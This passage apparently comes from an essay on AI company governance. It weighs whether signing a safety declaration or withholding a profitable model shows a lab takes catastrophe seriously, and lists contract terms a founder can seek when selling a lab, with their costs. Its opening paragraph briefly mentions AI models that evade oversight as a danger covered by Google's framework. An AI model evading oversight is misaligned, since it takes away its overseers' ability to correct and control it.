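Refusing to sign is also weak evidence. Google's framework already covers several of the same dangers, including models that evade oversight. Its lawyers may have been wary of another joint promise after the lawsuit, but OpenAI and Anthropic signed despite being defendants in the same case, and Meta did not sign even though it was not a defendant. The companies may have been reacting more to the politics of the document, which the United States did not sign, than to its content.

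Signing such a declaration can be weak evidence that a company takes catastrophe seriously. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious company would sign 60% of the time and an unserious one would sign 50% of the time to please governments. An observer who starts at 50% should then put the chance that a company is serious at 55% if it signed and 44% if it didn't. Withholding a profitable model can be stronger evidence. If a serious company would do so 30% of the time and an unserious one only 5%, seeing a company do it should raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 86%.

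An executive's public statements may also be a poor guide to the company's plans, because the executive may not control the company. Hassabis no longer ran Google's laboratory day to day when he backed Amodei, yet the plaintiffs treated his post as part of an agreement by Google. Zuckerberg's statement is a better guide to Meta's plans, since he can carry it out. Other executives may now say less for fear of being named in a lawsuit, so their silence will also be harder to interpret.

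### Terms for someone negotiating a sale

A founder who fears that the acquirer's view will prevail can ask for terms that address each premise, but the seller has to give something up for each of them.

| Reason the owner might prevail | Term to ask for | Cost to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps the final decision | An outside trustee must consent to releases and high-risk internal uses | A lower price, and some buyers will withdraw |
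| The owner's interests favour speed | A guaranteed share of computing power for safety work, and no bonuses tied to launch dates | A lower price, and less money for founders if the products succeed |
| Staff adapt or leave | The laboratory hires its own people, and may leave as a group with a licence to its technology if the buyer breaks the terms | Longer commitments from the founders, and a discount because the team might go |
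| Nobody can enforce a safeguard | A party outside the buyer's control signs the contract and can sue over every term at the buyer's expense | A slower sale, and founders who can't waive the terms later |

How much a guarantee costs the buyer depends on what the buyer would have done anyway. Suppose the buyer already planned to spend $20 million a year on safety research, and the seller wants a guaranteed $50 million a year for ten years. The guarantee adds $300 million to the buyer's costs. Deducting all of that from a $650 million sale price would cut the price by almost half. A buyer desperate for researchers might absorb the cost, as Google did when it accepted DeepMind's conditions, though those didn't commit Google to a particular sum.

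The contract should cover any model that uses the team's work or meets a stated threshold for dangerous capabilities, so that the buyer can't escape it by merging teams. It should also assign the rights to an office or a trustee, because a founder who holds them personally may change jobs or change their mind.

A seller with little bargaining power should probably ask for one narrow promise that an outsider can enforce, such as a published safety report before each release. The buyer can more easily break a broad promise that only the subsidiary can enforce, even if it sounds better in an announcement. The founders would have to accept that the outsider could also enforce the promise against them, and that they could not waive the report even if they came to believe a launch was too urgent to wait for it.

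A licence-and-hire deal gives the old company another way to make its view of the risk count, because it survives outside the buyer's control. It could grant a licence that ends if the buyer breaks a safety condition, and then sue if the buyer kept using the technology. Inflection could have asked Microsoft for such a licence, but its investors would have had to accept a smaller fee or a longer negotiation for a condition that brought them no money. The licence would also give less protection as the hired team replaced the licensed technology with its own, which in AI might take only a year or two.
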